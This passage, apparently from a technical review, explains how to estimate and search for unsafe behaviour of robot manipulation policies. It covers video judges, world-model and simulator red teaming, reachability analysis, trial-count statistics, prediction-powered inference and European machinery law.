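Even if the video is right, somebody or something has to notice the accident in it. Li and colleagues compared people with the language model GPT-5.4 as judges. Both ranked the video models in a similar order, but GPT-5.4 was more lenient, especially about physical contact. For ordinary instructions, people gave Kling 0.53 for the contact between arm and object, and GPT-5.4 gave it 0.76. (GPT-5.4 scored the whole benchmark and people only a sample, so a little of the gap may come from the choice of videos.)

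A judge designed to measure task success can also be unsuitable for detecting harm. WorldFailBench instructs its automatic judges to count a task as successful once the goal state appears, even if it is later undone, and not to assess whether the robot proceeded properly. These instructions are sensible for measuring success, but under them a robot arm that shelves a mug and then sweeps a vase to the floor would be judged successful.

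Suppose a judge for harm detects 80% of accidents and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe episodes. If the videos show an accident in 1% of episodes, the judge reports

0.80 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.75%

Of 1,000 videos, it flags about 58, and only eight of those contain an accident. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and S the reported rate, a developer can work backwards:

corrected rate = (S − f) / (d − f)

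Here that gives (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 1%, the true rate. But small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate change the result a lot. If the developer assumes 5% and the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the corrected rate is 2.3%. If it is really 4%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,900 human-labelled safe videos. These should be generated videos, because a judge may react differently to real ones.

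People can usually save time by reviewing only the flagged videos, which here means watching 58 instead of 1,000. Their review also removes the false alarms, so the eight confirmed accidents only need to be divided by the 80% detection rate, which gives ten accidents in 1,000 videos. WorldFailBench used a similar method for task success. Two language models judged every video, and an expert settled the one in ten on which they disagreed.

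None of this corrects the world model's own errors. In the earlier example, the policy really topples the vase in 5% of episodes, but the world model hides 60% of these accidents, so the videos show an accident in only 2% of episodes. The judge flags 0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5% of episodes, which looks cautious because it is above the real rate. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the estimate to 2%, which matches the videos but is less than half the real rate. To measure how many accidents the world model hides, a developer has to replay in it the actions from episodes known to have caused harm, and count how many of the accidents appear. A physics simulator could supply such episodes without breaking anything, as one did for the 144 failed tasks in DreamTrue's test.

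## How are dangerous situations found before deployment?

A simulator or world model can reveal an accident only in a scene where one can happen, and few random test scenes allow one, so developers search for dangerous scenes on purpose, a practice known as red teaming. They can edit photographs, steer generated video towards a described accident, or push a physics simulator, step by step, towards one. In tests with props, a real robot has repeated unsafe behaviour found this way. But researchers who publish such searches rarely measure how many dangers the searches missed, and counting accidents in hand-picked scenes does not show how often a robot behaves unsafely overall.

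### Finding a failure and counting failures

Suppose a vase stands in the arm's path in one in every 200 kitchen scenes, and the policy knocks it over in a tenth of those scenes. The unsafe rate is then 1 in 2,000. A developer who runs 200 random episodes has a 90% chance of seeing no accident. Nearly all of those episodes have no vase in the way, so they don't test how the policy handles one.

If the developer puts a vase in the robot's path in every episode, the policy will knock it over in about 20 of the 200. This proves that the policy can knock over a vase, and the recordings show how. It does not mean that the policy knocks over vases in 10% of episodes in a customer's kitchen.

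To show that a failure can happen, a tester can use any method that finds one, and a single confirmed case can be enough to send a policy back for more training. Estimating how often the failure happens also requires knowing how common each tested scene is in normal use. Suppose a vase is in the robot's path in 500 of 1,000 test episodes, but in only 0.5% of normal kitchen scenes. Each vase episode then gets a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. This is the same importance weighting as for logged data, except that the tester chose the scenes and so knows the test probabilities. If 50 vases topple, the estimated rate of toppling in normal use is (50 × 0.01)/1,000 = 0.05%.

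The other 500 episodes each have a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. One accident among them would add 0.2 percentage points, four times the original estimate. The tester also needs data to support the 0.5% figure, such as photographs of customers' kitchens.

### Predicting failures from an edited photograph

The cheapest search does not run the policy through an episode at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edit the first image of an episode and measure how unfamiliar the result is to the policy. Their system, RoboART, works like this:

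1. The tester describes a change in words, such as a person standing close to the table.
2. An image editor produces four edited versions of a photograph from an ordinary episode. A vision-language model picks the best one, or discards all four if none matches the description.
3. The policy's own network turns the edited image into a list of numbers, its embedding. A program compares this with the embeddings of ordinary images and averages the distances to the nearest few.
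4. If the average distance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the image as an anomaly.

The distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The threshold depends on how well the policy does in ordinary scenes. If it succeeds in 65% of them, the program sets the threshold so that it flags 35% of ordinary images. The prediction for a changed scene is then

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged

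If the program flags 90 of 100 edited images, it predicts a success rate of 10%. The threshold makes the predicted and actual success rates match in ordinary scenes. Majumdar and colleagues hypothesise that the rates will still match when the scene changes, but nothing guarantees this.

They tested the hypothesis with two policies that grasp objects with a Kuka arm, each with a success rate of about 65% in ordinary scenes. The twelve changes were three colours of lighting, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person near the table, and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 real attempts under each change, more than 500 trials in total. The rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points.

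Majumdar and colleagues say an error of 19 points is roughly what noise would produce with 20 trials. That seems to overstate the noise, because chance variation in 20 trials would produce an average error of at most about 9 points. The first policy's error is close to that, but the second's is about twice as large. The image editor doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they ran the anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed scenes, the errors were 20 and 21 points, although they had only about 20 photographs per change.

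Even so, the ranking is useful because people would find it hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while having a person close to the table hardly affected it. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to harm one policy's performance most. Training the policy further on these demonstrations made it two to seven times as successful under those changes, and two to five times as successful under other light and table colours.

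These figures all concern grasping, not harm, and unfamiliarity is a poor measure of danger. A red tablecloth may be unfamiliar but harmless, while a vase that the robot could knock over when reaching for a mug may look entirely familiar. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect changes the cameras don't show, such as an object that looks the same but is heavier.

*WorldEval* describes another warning sign based on unfamiliarity, in which the generated video breaks up. Li and colleagues built a world model whose video generator receives the numbers the policy's network produces just before it computes the robot's commands, rather than the commands themselves. In one test, a real robot unexpectedly raised both arms straight up, and the video generated for the same policy broke up into a mosaic. Li and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned its internal representation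 badly, so the generator could not interpret it. They conclude that the system can identify dangerous actions and serve as a safeguard.

One example does not support that conclusion. A mosaic shows that the generator received input it could not use, which does not mean the policy would hurt anyone. A well-trained policy that smoothly pushes a vase off a shelf might produce a clear video, and a harmless but unusual movement might produce a mosaic. Li and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. An intact video is no reason to trust a policy, though a broken one is a good reason to inspect the policy before connecting it to a robot.

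### Google DeepMind's search for unsafe behaviour

Finding dangerous behaviour requires a scene where something could be harmed and a rollout that shows what the policy does there. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a Google DeepMind team generated user requests, each paired with an edited image of a robot's table, and then ran a policy in a world model starting from that image.

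They left out requests that are dangerous whatever the robot does, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate filter can reject those without testing the policy. For the remaining scenarios, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checked three conditions and kept only those that met all of them:

- The scene contains a hazard, meaning at least one object that could be unsafe for the robot to handle, such as a sharp knife or a full glass.
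- Neither the request nor the image is enough by itself to work out what would be safe.
- Something is ambiguous or a person is within reach. For example, the request might be to "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is dangerous, or to put something "on the counter" when part of the counter is too close to the edge.

In one scenario, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a human hand was near the block. In the generated video, the gripper moved towards the block and touched the hand. In another scenario, the robot had to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it, and it closed the lid without moving the scissors. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

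This is the best published evidence that a world model can find semantic safety failures before anyone stages them. But these failures may be relatively easy to predict. The world model receives the planned path of the arms as input, so if that path passes through a hand, the model has to show little more than the arm following it. Predicting whether a vase topples after a light touch is harder, because the outcome depends on friction and balance. The first filter also favours objects that are dangerous to handle, so it might not select a scene in which the robot handles a harmless mug and its elbow hits a vase.

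Choromanski and colleagues present examples and do not report how many scenarios they ran, how many videos showed unsafe behaviour, or how many dangers the search missed. Suppose another team runs 500 scenarios and marks 50 videos as unsafe. To find out how reliable the search is, it has to stage samples of both groups with props:

| Verdict from the video | Scenarios | Staged with props | Unsafe on the robot | Estimated total unsafe |
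|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 50 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Safe | 450 | 45 | 2 | 20 |

Half the alarms would be false, and the search would have found about 25 of 45 real dangers. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on only two accidents. Choromanski and colleagues' replications cover only a few selected cases from the first row of the table. Without data for the second row, a developer whose search finds no dangers cannot tell whether the policy is safe or the world model fails to predict accidents.

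### Steering generated video towards an accident

A world model can also miss an accident by chance. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may or may not spill. A diffusion model produces one outcome or the other depending on the random noise it starts from, and evaluators usually generate only one video. If 5% of starting noises lead to a spill, an evaluator who generates ten videos still has only a 40% chance of seeing one.

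Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the noise that leads to the accident. They describe the accident in words and ask a vision-language model whether the generated video shows it. The score is

log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

A program then changes the noise in the direction that raises the score, generates a new video, and repeats this ten times. The robot's actions stay the same throughout.

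Unlimited changes to the noise would ruin the video, because the world model has only learned to handle ordinary random noise. For Ctrl-World, the world model by Guo and colleagues, the noise consists of 57,600 random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Treated as a vector, such a list almost always has a length close to √57,600 = 240. The program therefore penalises noise that is much longer or shorter, as well as patterns that random numbers would not normally contain.

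Seo and colleagues first trained Ctrl-World further on 100 to 250 recordings of each of six tasks, including failed attempts. They then replayed the actions from 100 other failed attempts. World models tend to turn real failures into successes, and steering counteracts this. It increased the share of the 100 failures that appeared in the video from 54% to 94%. The result concerns task failure, although in three of the six tasks failure means spilling coffee beans or sweets, which many owners would consider minor harm.

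The 94% does not measure false alarms, since a model that always showed failure would score 100%. A program told to produce an accident may produce one that is physically impossible. Seo and colleagues tested this most rigorously with a simulated toy car whose steering command has a 20% chance of being reversed at each step. They simulated each of 5,000 test drives 10,000 times to find out whether the car could ever enter a forbidden circle. Steering the model toward accidents found most of the drives in which the car could enter the circle and raised few false alarms. Without the penalties on unusual noise, the model showed many accidents that could not happen.

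Two further tests had similar results. Steering did not produce spills from a closed coffee bag or from an open bag of sticky sweets. It also did not produce collisions in a driving model trained without examples of them. In one of the driving videos, the other car vanished.

The objection still partly applies to manipulation. Seo and colleagues call an outcome plausible if the world model can generate it from ordinary noise, and they say explicitly that it need not be physically possible. The toy car's world model had learned a very simple system from 4,000 drives, so its range of outcomes was probably close to the true one. A model of hands, bags and beans can be wrong in many more ways. The driving test also raises the concern that steering may be unable to make a vase topple if the world model has never learned from one toppling. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the movement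 is safe.

Steering also predicted failure for some robot movements that had succeeded when recorded. Seo and colleagues argue that these predictions are not necessarily false alarms, because a risky movement can succeed by luck. That is reasonable, but checking it requires repeating the same movement many times, on the robot or in a good physics simulator.

There is indirect evidence that the alarms were useful. The policy π0.5 succeeded 71% of the time when trained on 40 successful demonstrations per task, with those that failed under steering given a tenth of the usual weight. It succeeded 39% of the time when all demonstrations had equal weight. If the alarms had been random, reducing those weights would probably not have helped.

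A developer cannot use steered videos to estimate how often an accident would happen. If the world model produces a spill from 5% of random noises, its estimate of the risk is 5%. Steering chooses the noise, so the share of steered videos that show a spill does not measure that risk. Steering can also search only for accidents that somebody thought to describe. The current version adjusts each one-second piece of video separately, so it may miss an accident that requires a slip in one piece and a knock in a later one. Each video can take several minutes to generate.

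### States in which nothing can prevent the accident

Reachability analysis works out the states from which a robot can no longer prevent a failure. For example, it may be too late for the robot to save a steeply tilting vase, even though the vase has not fallen yet. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes latent-space reachability, a version for robots with cameras in which each state is a compressed description of the scene that a world model computes from the images.

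A classifier, trained on recordings labelled safe or unsafe, gives each state a margin l, which is negative if the accident has happened. The value V is the lowest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. It satisfies

V(state) = min{ l(state), highest V the robot can reach in the next step }

Suppose the robot can still steady a vase that tilts by 10 degrees but not one that tilts by 30:

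| Vase | Margin l | Best next state | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | Upright | 1 |
| Tilted 10° | 0.5 | Upright | 0.5 |
| Tilted 30° | 0.2 | Fallen | −1 |
| Fallen | −1 | Fallen | −1 |

At 30 degrees the margin is still positive, but the value V is already −1. Nobody can fill in such a table by hand for camera images, so a reinforcement-learning program estimates V by trying out actions in the world model.

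In Cao and Bansal's main simulated task, which is close to the mug example, a Franka arm has to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model and the margin on 3,000 scripted episodes, including 1,286 failures, more than a lab could easily record with real vases.

If the world model is wrong, so is V. In one of the paper's examples, an uncorrected system took control only when the vase had tilted too far to save. The correction compares the state that the world model predicted with the state computed from the next camera image. The program then looks for the lowest value in a region around the next prediction, and this region is larger when recent errors are larger. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4 and the robot must switch to a safe action at 0.15 or below. If the region contains a state with a value of 0.05, the robot switches.

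In simulation under normal conditions, the correction led to the fewest safety failures of the methods compared, with a similar success rate. A competing method, which measures how much several prediction networks disagree, had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal deliberately disturbed the world model, but it often left the robot stuck. In a separate test with a simulated car on a slippery patch, this method gave no warning because its networks all made the same wrong prediction. Developers should therefore be careful about treating agreement between similar models as evidence that they are right.

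Cao and Bansal tested their method against others on a real robot arm, which had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Failure was harmless, since it only meant missing the bin. They replayed recorded movements in 480 runs and counted how many failures each method prevented. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing method prevented half as many failures as theirs.

All of this concerns a filter that runs while the robot is moving, and Cao and Bansal say that it provides no formal safety guarantee. Before deployment, its value function could still help a tester in two ways:

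- The tester could mark the moments in simulated rollouts when V becomes negative or nearly so, including close calls that ended well, and start further episodes from there.
- A scene with a negative V at the start would be one that no policy can complete safely. This could help explain results like Fan and colleagues' drawer task, in which every successful episode broke a safety condition.

A positive value means only that some sequence of actions would avoid the accident, so the target policy may still be unsafe. The correction also needs observations from outside the world model, such as from a physics simulator or a recording. A purely generated rollout has no such observations to compare the predictions with.

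### Rare accidents in physics simulators

A physics simulator gives the tester exact distances and can return to an earlier moment, which makes two further methods possible. The first, adaptive search, uses the results of each batch of episodes to choose the next batch. A tester might run 100 random scenes and record the smallest distance between the arm and the vase in each. A program keeps the ten scenes with the smallest distances, makes new scenes by slightly shifting the objects in them, and runs the policy again. If the policy can cause an accident, most scenes will come close to one after a few rounds.

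This works only if the distance shrinks gradually. Some failures appear abruptly, as with the turned bottle in *WorldFailBench*, and a search could easily miss a narrow range of dangerous positions if the distance stayed large at the neighbouring ones. Like any search for the worst case, it also finds accidents without estimating how often they would happen.

The second method, importance splitting, does estimate a rate. It divides a rare accident into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose a policy topples the vase in 1 of 2,000 episodes, and the tester doesn't know this:

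| Stage | Runs | Reach the next stage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode → arm within 2 cm of the vase | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Within 2 cm → contact | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Contact → vase topples | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |

Whenever a run reaches a new stage, the simulator saves the complete state. The next 1,000 runs start from the saved states, about ten from each. The estimated unsafe rate is the product of the shares:

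0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

With 3,000 ordinary episodes, the tester would expect only 1.5 accidents and have a 22% chance of seeing none. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the splitting estimate is about 19% of the rate itself. Ordinary simulation would need about 54,000 episodes to be as precise. Splitting's actual advantage is smaller, because runs that start from the same saved state tend to end similarly.

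For a learned policy, the tester also has to save whatever the policy carries over from one step to the next, such as the rest of an action chunk. The copies then need new randomness, or all ten will repeat the same movement. Diffusion policies already draw random numbers to generate actions. For a deterministic policy, the tester could add small disturbances, but they should be no larger than those in real use, because larger ones would change the rate.

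The stages also have to include every route to the accident. If the tester measures distance from the gripper instead of the whole arm, the elbow could topple the vase in a run that never reaches the second stage, and that run would count as safe. Cao and Bansal's shelf task would be a good place to try the method on manipulation, since it already varies the starting positions of the globe and the vase, but they used it to test their filter, not to estimate a rare accident rate.

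Splitting reduces the number of runs needed but does not make the simulator more accurate. If real vases topple in 10% of contacts and simulated ones in 5%, the estimated unsafe rate will be half the true one, however many runs the tester adds. The tester can use the states saved just before contact to choose which situations to reproduce with props. A few dozen real contacts could then directly check the share that topple a vase.

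## How many simulated and real trials does a safety claim need?

If a developer searches for dangerous scenes, retrains the policy on them and then finds no more accidents, the strength of the safety claim depends on how many trials were run and how many of them were real. About 300 real trials without an unsafe episode support the claim that fewer than 1% of episodes are unsafe, and a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. In tests on a robot arm, adding simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed by a fifth to a quarter, but those tests measured task progress. The reduction is much smaller for rare harm. European machinery law requires manufacturers to estimate risks and document their tests, but its rules on risk assessment set no minimum number of trials.

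### When nothing has gone wrong

If a policy's true unsafe rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. Each accident raises the limit, so the developer needs more trials to support the same claim:

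| Accidents seen | 95% upper limit | Trials to claim "below 1%" | Trials to claim "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 78,000 |

At the manual rate that Sandhu and colleagues measured, 300 trials take about 20 hours of robot time. For one version of one policy, 30,000 trials take about 2,000 hours of robot time and 1,200 hours of human time. Requiring a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 is still reasonable, because a thousand robots that each do 20 tasks a day would topple two vases a day at that rate.

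*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies report success rates from only about 20 to 40 trials. Even 40 trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 7%. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions while three policies flipped and served a toy pancake with two arms. Policy A had no collisions in 18 trials, B had two in 17, and C had none in 23. The upper limits for A and C are 15% and 12%, so either could collide as often as B did. If A and B were equally prone to collisions, two collisions across their 35 trials would both occur in B's trials about 23% of the time.

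When accidents are this rare, one disputed episode can change the result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called this a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the person who writes the success criteria not do the scoring.

A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true unsafe rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without an accident, while one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

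### More simulation does not remove bias

Thirty thousand simulated episodes are cheap, and the same formula applies to them. But the limit it gives is a limit on the simulated unsafe rate. In the first vase example, a policy toppled the vase in 2% of real episodes but in only 0.5% of simulated ones, because the simulated vase was too heavy. The results approach the wrong number as the test grows:

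| Simulated episodes | Expected result | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.007 |

The standard error measures only the scatter between repeated simulations. It shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, while the 1.5-point bias stays the same. If the developer's limit is 1%, this policy might fail a small simulated test by chance but will almost certainly pass a very large one. The developer needs real trials to find out about the bias.

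### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Astronomers, for example, can have a computer classify a large number of galaxies and then use a small set of human labels to correct the computer's average. In SureSim, Badithela and colleagues apply the same idea to robots, with simulated episodes as the predictions and real trials as the measurements:

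1. Draw scenes at random from those in which the robot will work.
2. Copy every scene into the simulator and run the policy there.
3. Choose a few of these scenes at random and run the policy in them on the real robot too.
4. Average all the simulated results, then add the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired scenes.

In symbols, with Y for a real result and f for a simulated one:

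estimate = average f over all scenes + average (Y − f) over the pairs

If the simulator understates the unsafe rate by 1.5 points, the second term is 1.5 points on average and cancels the bias. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but its accuracy determines how precise the result is. With n pairs and N simulated episodes, the variance of the estimate is roughly

variance of (Y − f) / n + variance of f / N

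The second part becomes negligible with enough simulated episodes, while the first depends only on the pairs. Real trials alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so adding the simulator helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results.

The differences vary less when the simulator predicts which scenes will go well and which badly. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired scenes, and σ is the standard deviation of each, simulation helps when

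ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

If real and simulated results have equal variance, their correlation ρ has to exceed 0.5. Most simulator studies report a different correlation, which compares the average success rates of several policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly without predicting in which scenes any one of them will fail.

### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka arm that had to pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. One was a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used a commercial tool to generate a 3D model of each from a single photograph. More than 2,100 further models came from the RoboCasa collection. They scored each real attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (task complete), so the results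 measure task progress.

| Policy and test | Correlation ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

More simulation would not have saved many more real trials. For π0 with four starting positions, the confidence interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulated evaluations. Even when Badithela and colleagues resampled the objects to get 50,000 simulated evaluations, the main method stopped improving within the first 5,000.

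The results are also too imprecise for a safety decision. For the diffusion policy, 60 pairs of real and simulated results plus 700 additional simulations gave a 90% interval 16 percentage points wide on average, compared with 18.7 points for the real results alone. Each real result was an average over five starting positions, so the 60 results took 300 real rollouts.

The third test is the most relevant to safety because π0 rarely did badly, just as a good policy rarely breaks anything. Its average real score was 0.983. The few poor real results were unrelated to the poor results in simulation, and including the simulated data only added noise.

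*Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*, a 2025 paper on self-driving, uses control variates to combine simulated and real tests, which weight the simulated results according to their measured correlation with the real ones. Badithela and colleagues tried this method on artificial data with a known true average. As they added simulated data, the confidence intervals became narrower than SureSim's in several settings, but then missed the true average more often than they should have. A developer couldn't detect this in practice, because the true average is unknown.

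*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same pairing of real and simulated trials, with scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting.

### A case in which pairing does not help

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated episodes, and 3% are unsafe. The developer then repeats 50 of the scenes on the real robot, with props:

| | Harm in simulation | No harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in reality | 1 | 3 |
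| No harm in reality | 1 | 45 |

In these 50 scenes, the unsafe rate is 8% in reality and 4% in simulation. The correction is therefore 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 3% + 4% = 7%.

Each difference is +1 in three scenes, −1 in one and 0 in the other 46, which gives a variance of 0.078. Under the normal approximation, which treats the error of an average as bell-shaped, the 95% margin is 7.8 points either way. The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 8% with a margin of 7.5 points, so adding the thousand simulated episodes made the estimate slightly less precise.

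Simulation did not help because harm rarely occurred in the same episodes in simulation and in reality. The correlation between the two is 0.32, and it would have to exceed 0.36 for simulation to help. Even the best possible weight for the simulator would reduce the margin only to just over 7 points, and choosing that weight would depend heavily on the single episode where harm occurred in both simulation and reality.

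A better simulator would help, but even a perfect one can fail this test if the developer simulates each scene only once. Suppose 5% of scenes are dangerous, the vase topples in 40% of attempts in those scenes, and it never topples elsewhere. The overall rate is 2%, and the simulator reproduces these rates exactly. In a dangerous scene, one real and one simulated attempt will still often end differently by chance. The variance of the differences is 0.024, compared with 0.0196 for the real results alone. If the developer instead averages many simulated runs of each scene, f is 0.4 in dangerous scenes and 0 in the others. The variance of the differences falls to 0.012, and the same precision takes about 39% fewer real trials than using real results alone.

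Badithela and colleagues similarly ran 20 simulated attempts around each real starting position and averaged the scores. They also gave the policy the same random seed in real and simulated trials so that its random choices would match more closely.

### Why rare accidents defeat the normal approximation

The normal approximation works when the trials include many accidents and many accident-free runs. It is poor for four accidents in 50 trials, where it gives an interval from 0.5% to 15.5%, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives 2.2% to 19.2%.

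The formula is dangerous when the paired trials contain no accidents. Suppose the simulated unsafe rate is 0.5% in 1,000 episodes, and none of the 50 pairs of real and simulated trials shows harm in either version. All the differences are then zero, and so is their measured variance, so the formula gives a correction of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. The final estimate is 0.5% with a margin of 0.44 points. The developer would report an unsafe rate below 1%, but the real trials support only an upper limit of about 6%. If the true rate is 2%, as with the heavy vase, 50 real trials have a 36% chance of containing no accident, so this mistake would be common.

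SureSim avoids it by using a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which tests each possible average with an imaginary series of bets. Suppose the average is an unsafe rate of 1%. A gambler starts with one euro and bets everything on each trial being safe, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. Every safe trial multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and the gambler loses it all at the first accident. If the rate really were 1%, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. After 299 safe trials the gambler has 20 euros, so the method rejects 1% as too high, in agreement with the 3/n rule. The actual algorithm bets less each time, so that one accident doesn't end the series, and it also works for partial scores and for differences.

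Simulation can do little to support claims about rare harm, because some real accidents may be of a kind that never occurs in simulation. If such accidents happen in 1% of real episodes, the developer needs about 300 real trials to be reasonably sure of seeing one, however many simulated episodes there are. A method that assumes nothing about the simulator has to allow for these accidents, so even with simulation it needs about 300 real trials without an accident to support a claim of "below 1%".

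A developer can reduce that number only by making assumptions. Suppose a vase is within the arm's reach in 2% of episodes, and nothing can break in the rest. To show that the overall breakage rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer has to show that it is below 0.5% in the episodes with a vase. That takes 600 clean trials with a vase in reach, instead of 30,000 across all episodes. The claim then depends on the 2% being right and on the other 98% being harmless.

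### Choosing the best of many versions

The 3/n rule applies to a policy that the developer chose before the test. Suppose the developer instead tests 20 versions for 300 episodes each and releases one that had no accidents. If every version has an accident in 1% of episodes, each has about a 5% chance of finishing the test without one, and there is a 63% chance that at least one version will. The developer would then claim that this version's accident rate is below 1%, although it is no safer than the other 19.

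Retraining after each accident can have the same effect. If the accident rate stays at 1% despite the changes, a developer who starts a new series of 300 trials after each accident has a better than even chance of getting a clean series within 14 attempts. Clean trials of earlier versions can't be added to the total, because they tested different policies.

One solution is to allow each of the 20 versions only a twentieth of the 5% risk of error. The limit then rises from 3/n to 6/n, so each version needs about 600 clean trials. Choosing a version with whatever tests are available, including simulated ones, and then running 300 new real trials on that version alone usually takes fewer real trials. Similarly, if a version was chosen partly because it was lucky in the 50 paired scenes, its PPI correction needs to come from new pairs.

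### Scenes that don't match those of use

All these limits apply only to the set of scenes from which the developer drew the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three of these positions and mostly failed from another, so their overall success rates of 72% and 80% depended strongly on how often the test used each position. Repeating the five positions 60 times each would give 300 trials but little evidence about a sixth position.

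If 2% of a customer's episodes are of a kind that never occurred in the test, the real unsafe rate can be up to two percentage points higher than the test suggests. To support a claimed unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000, untested kinds of scene would have to make up less than 1 in 10,000 episodes, or evaluators would have to know that those scenes are harmless. After enough lab trials, better information about customers' kitchens is therefore more useful than further trials.

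A mismatch can also arise between the simulated scenes and the real ones. PPI requires both to come from the same source, but no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues used RoboCasa objects for the additional simulations, after removing those unlike anything in their real set. In the test with four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The additional objects were apparently somewhat harder, and their lower scores pull the corrected estimate down to about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. This five-point error makes the policy look worse than it is. Easier additional scenes would have made it look better than it is, and the paired trials could not have corrected that.

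### What standards and the law ask for

ISO, the international standards organisation, revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers robots in workplaces that the public can't enter. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access, so it would not apply to an arm that shelves mugs in somebody's home. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including most of what used to be in ISO/TS 15066, the specification from which Fan and colleagues took their 200-newton limit.

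The standard's list of main changes includes functional safety, a force test and cybersecurity, but not machine learning. Much of the standard covers functions that limit a robot whatever program controls it, such as protective stops, speed monitoring, keeping a distance from people, and limits on power and force. For the safety-related control system, it refers to existing standards such as ISO 13849-1. It also has a chapter on verification and validation, and an annex on methods for both. ISO stresses that only a particular application, not a robot arm by itself, can be validated as collaborative, meaning that people and the robot share a space.

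In the European Union, the main law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies to machinery from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of a possible injury, and then eliminate the hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A gripper that may crush a hand clearly qualifies, while a toppling vase qualifies mainly if it could hurt somebody. Most unsafe rates from simulated benchmarks therefore don't measure the risks that manufacturers have to assess.

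Under the regulation, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The technical documentation must include the results of calculations, tests and inspections. If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the documentation must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data, and the testing and validation processes. These provisions don't distinguish simulated tests from real ones, and they don't set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. A manufacturer could include simulated results but would still have to show that the machine meets the requirements.

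Machine learning with self-evolving behaviour faces stricter rules when it ensures a safety function, meaning a function whose failure could increase a risk. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess such systems. This rule could cover a learned monitor that stops the arm when a hand comes near, but probably not a policy that only moves mugs and has separate safeguards around it.

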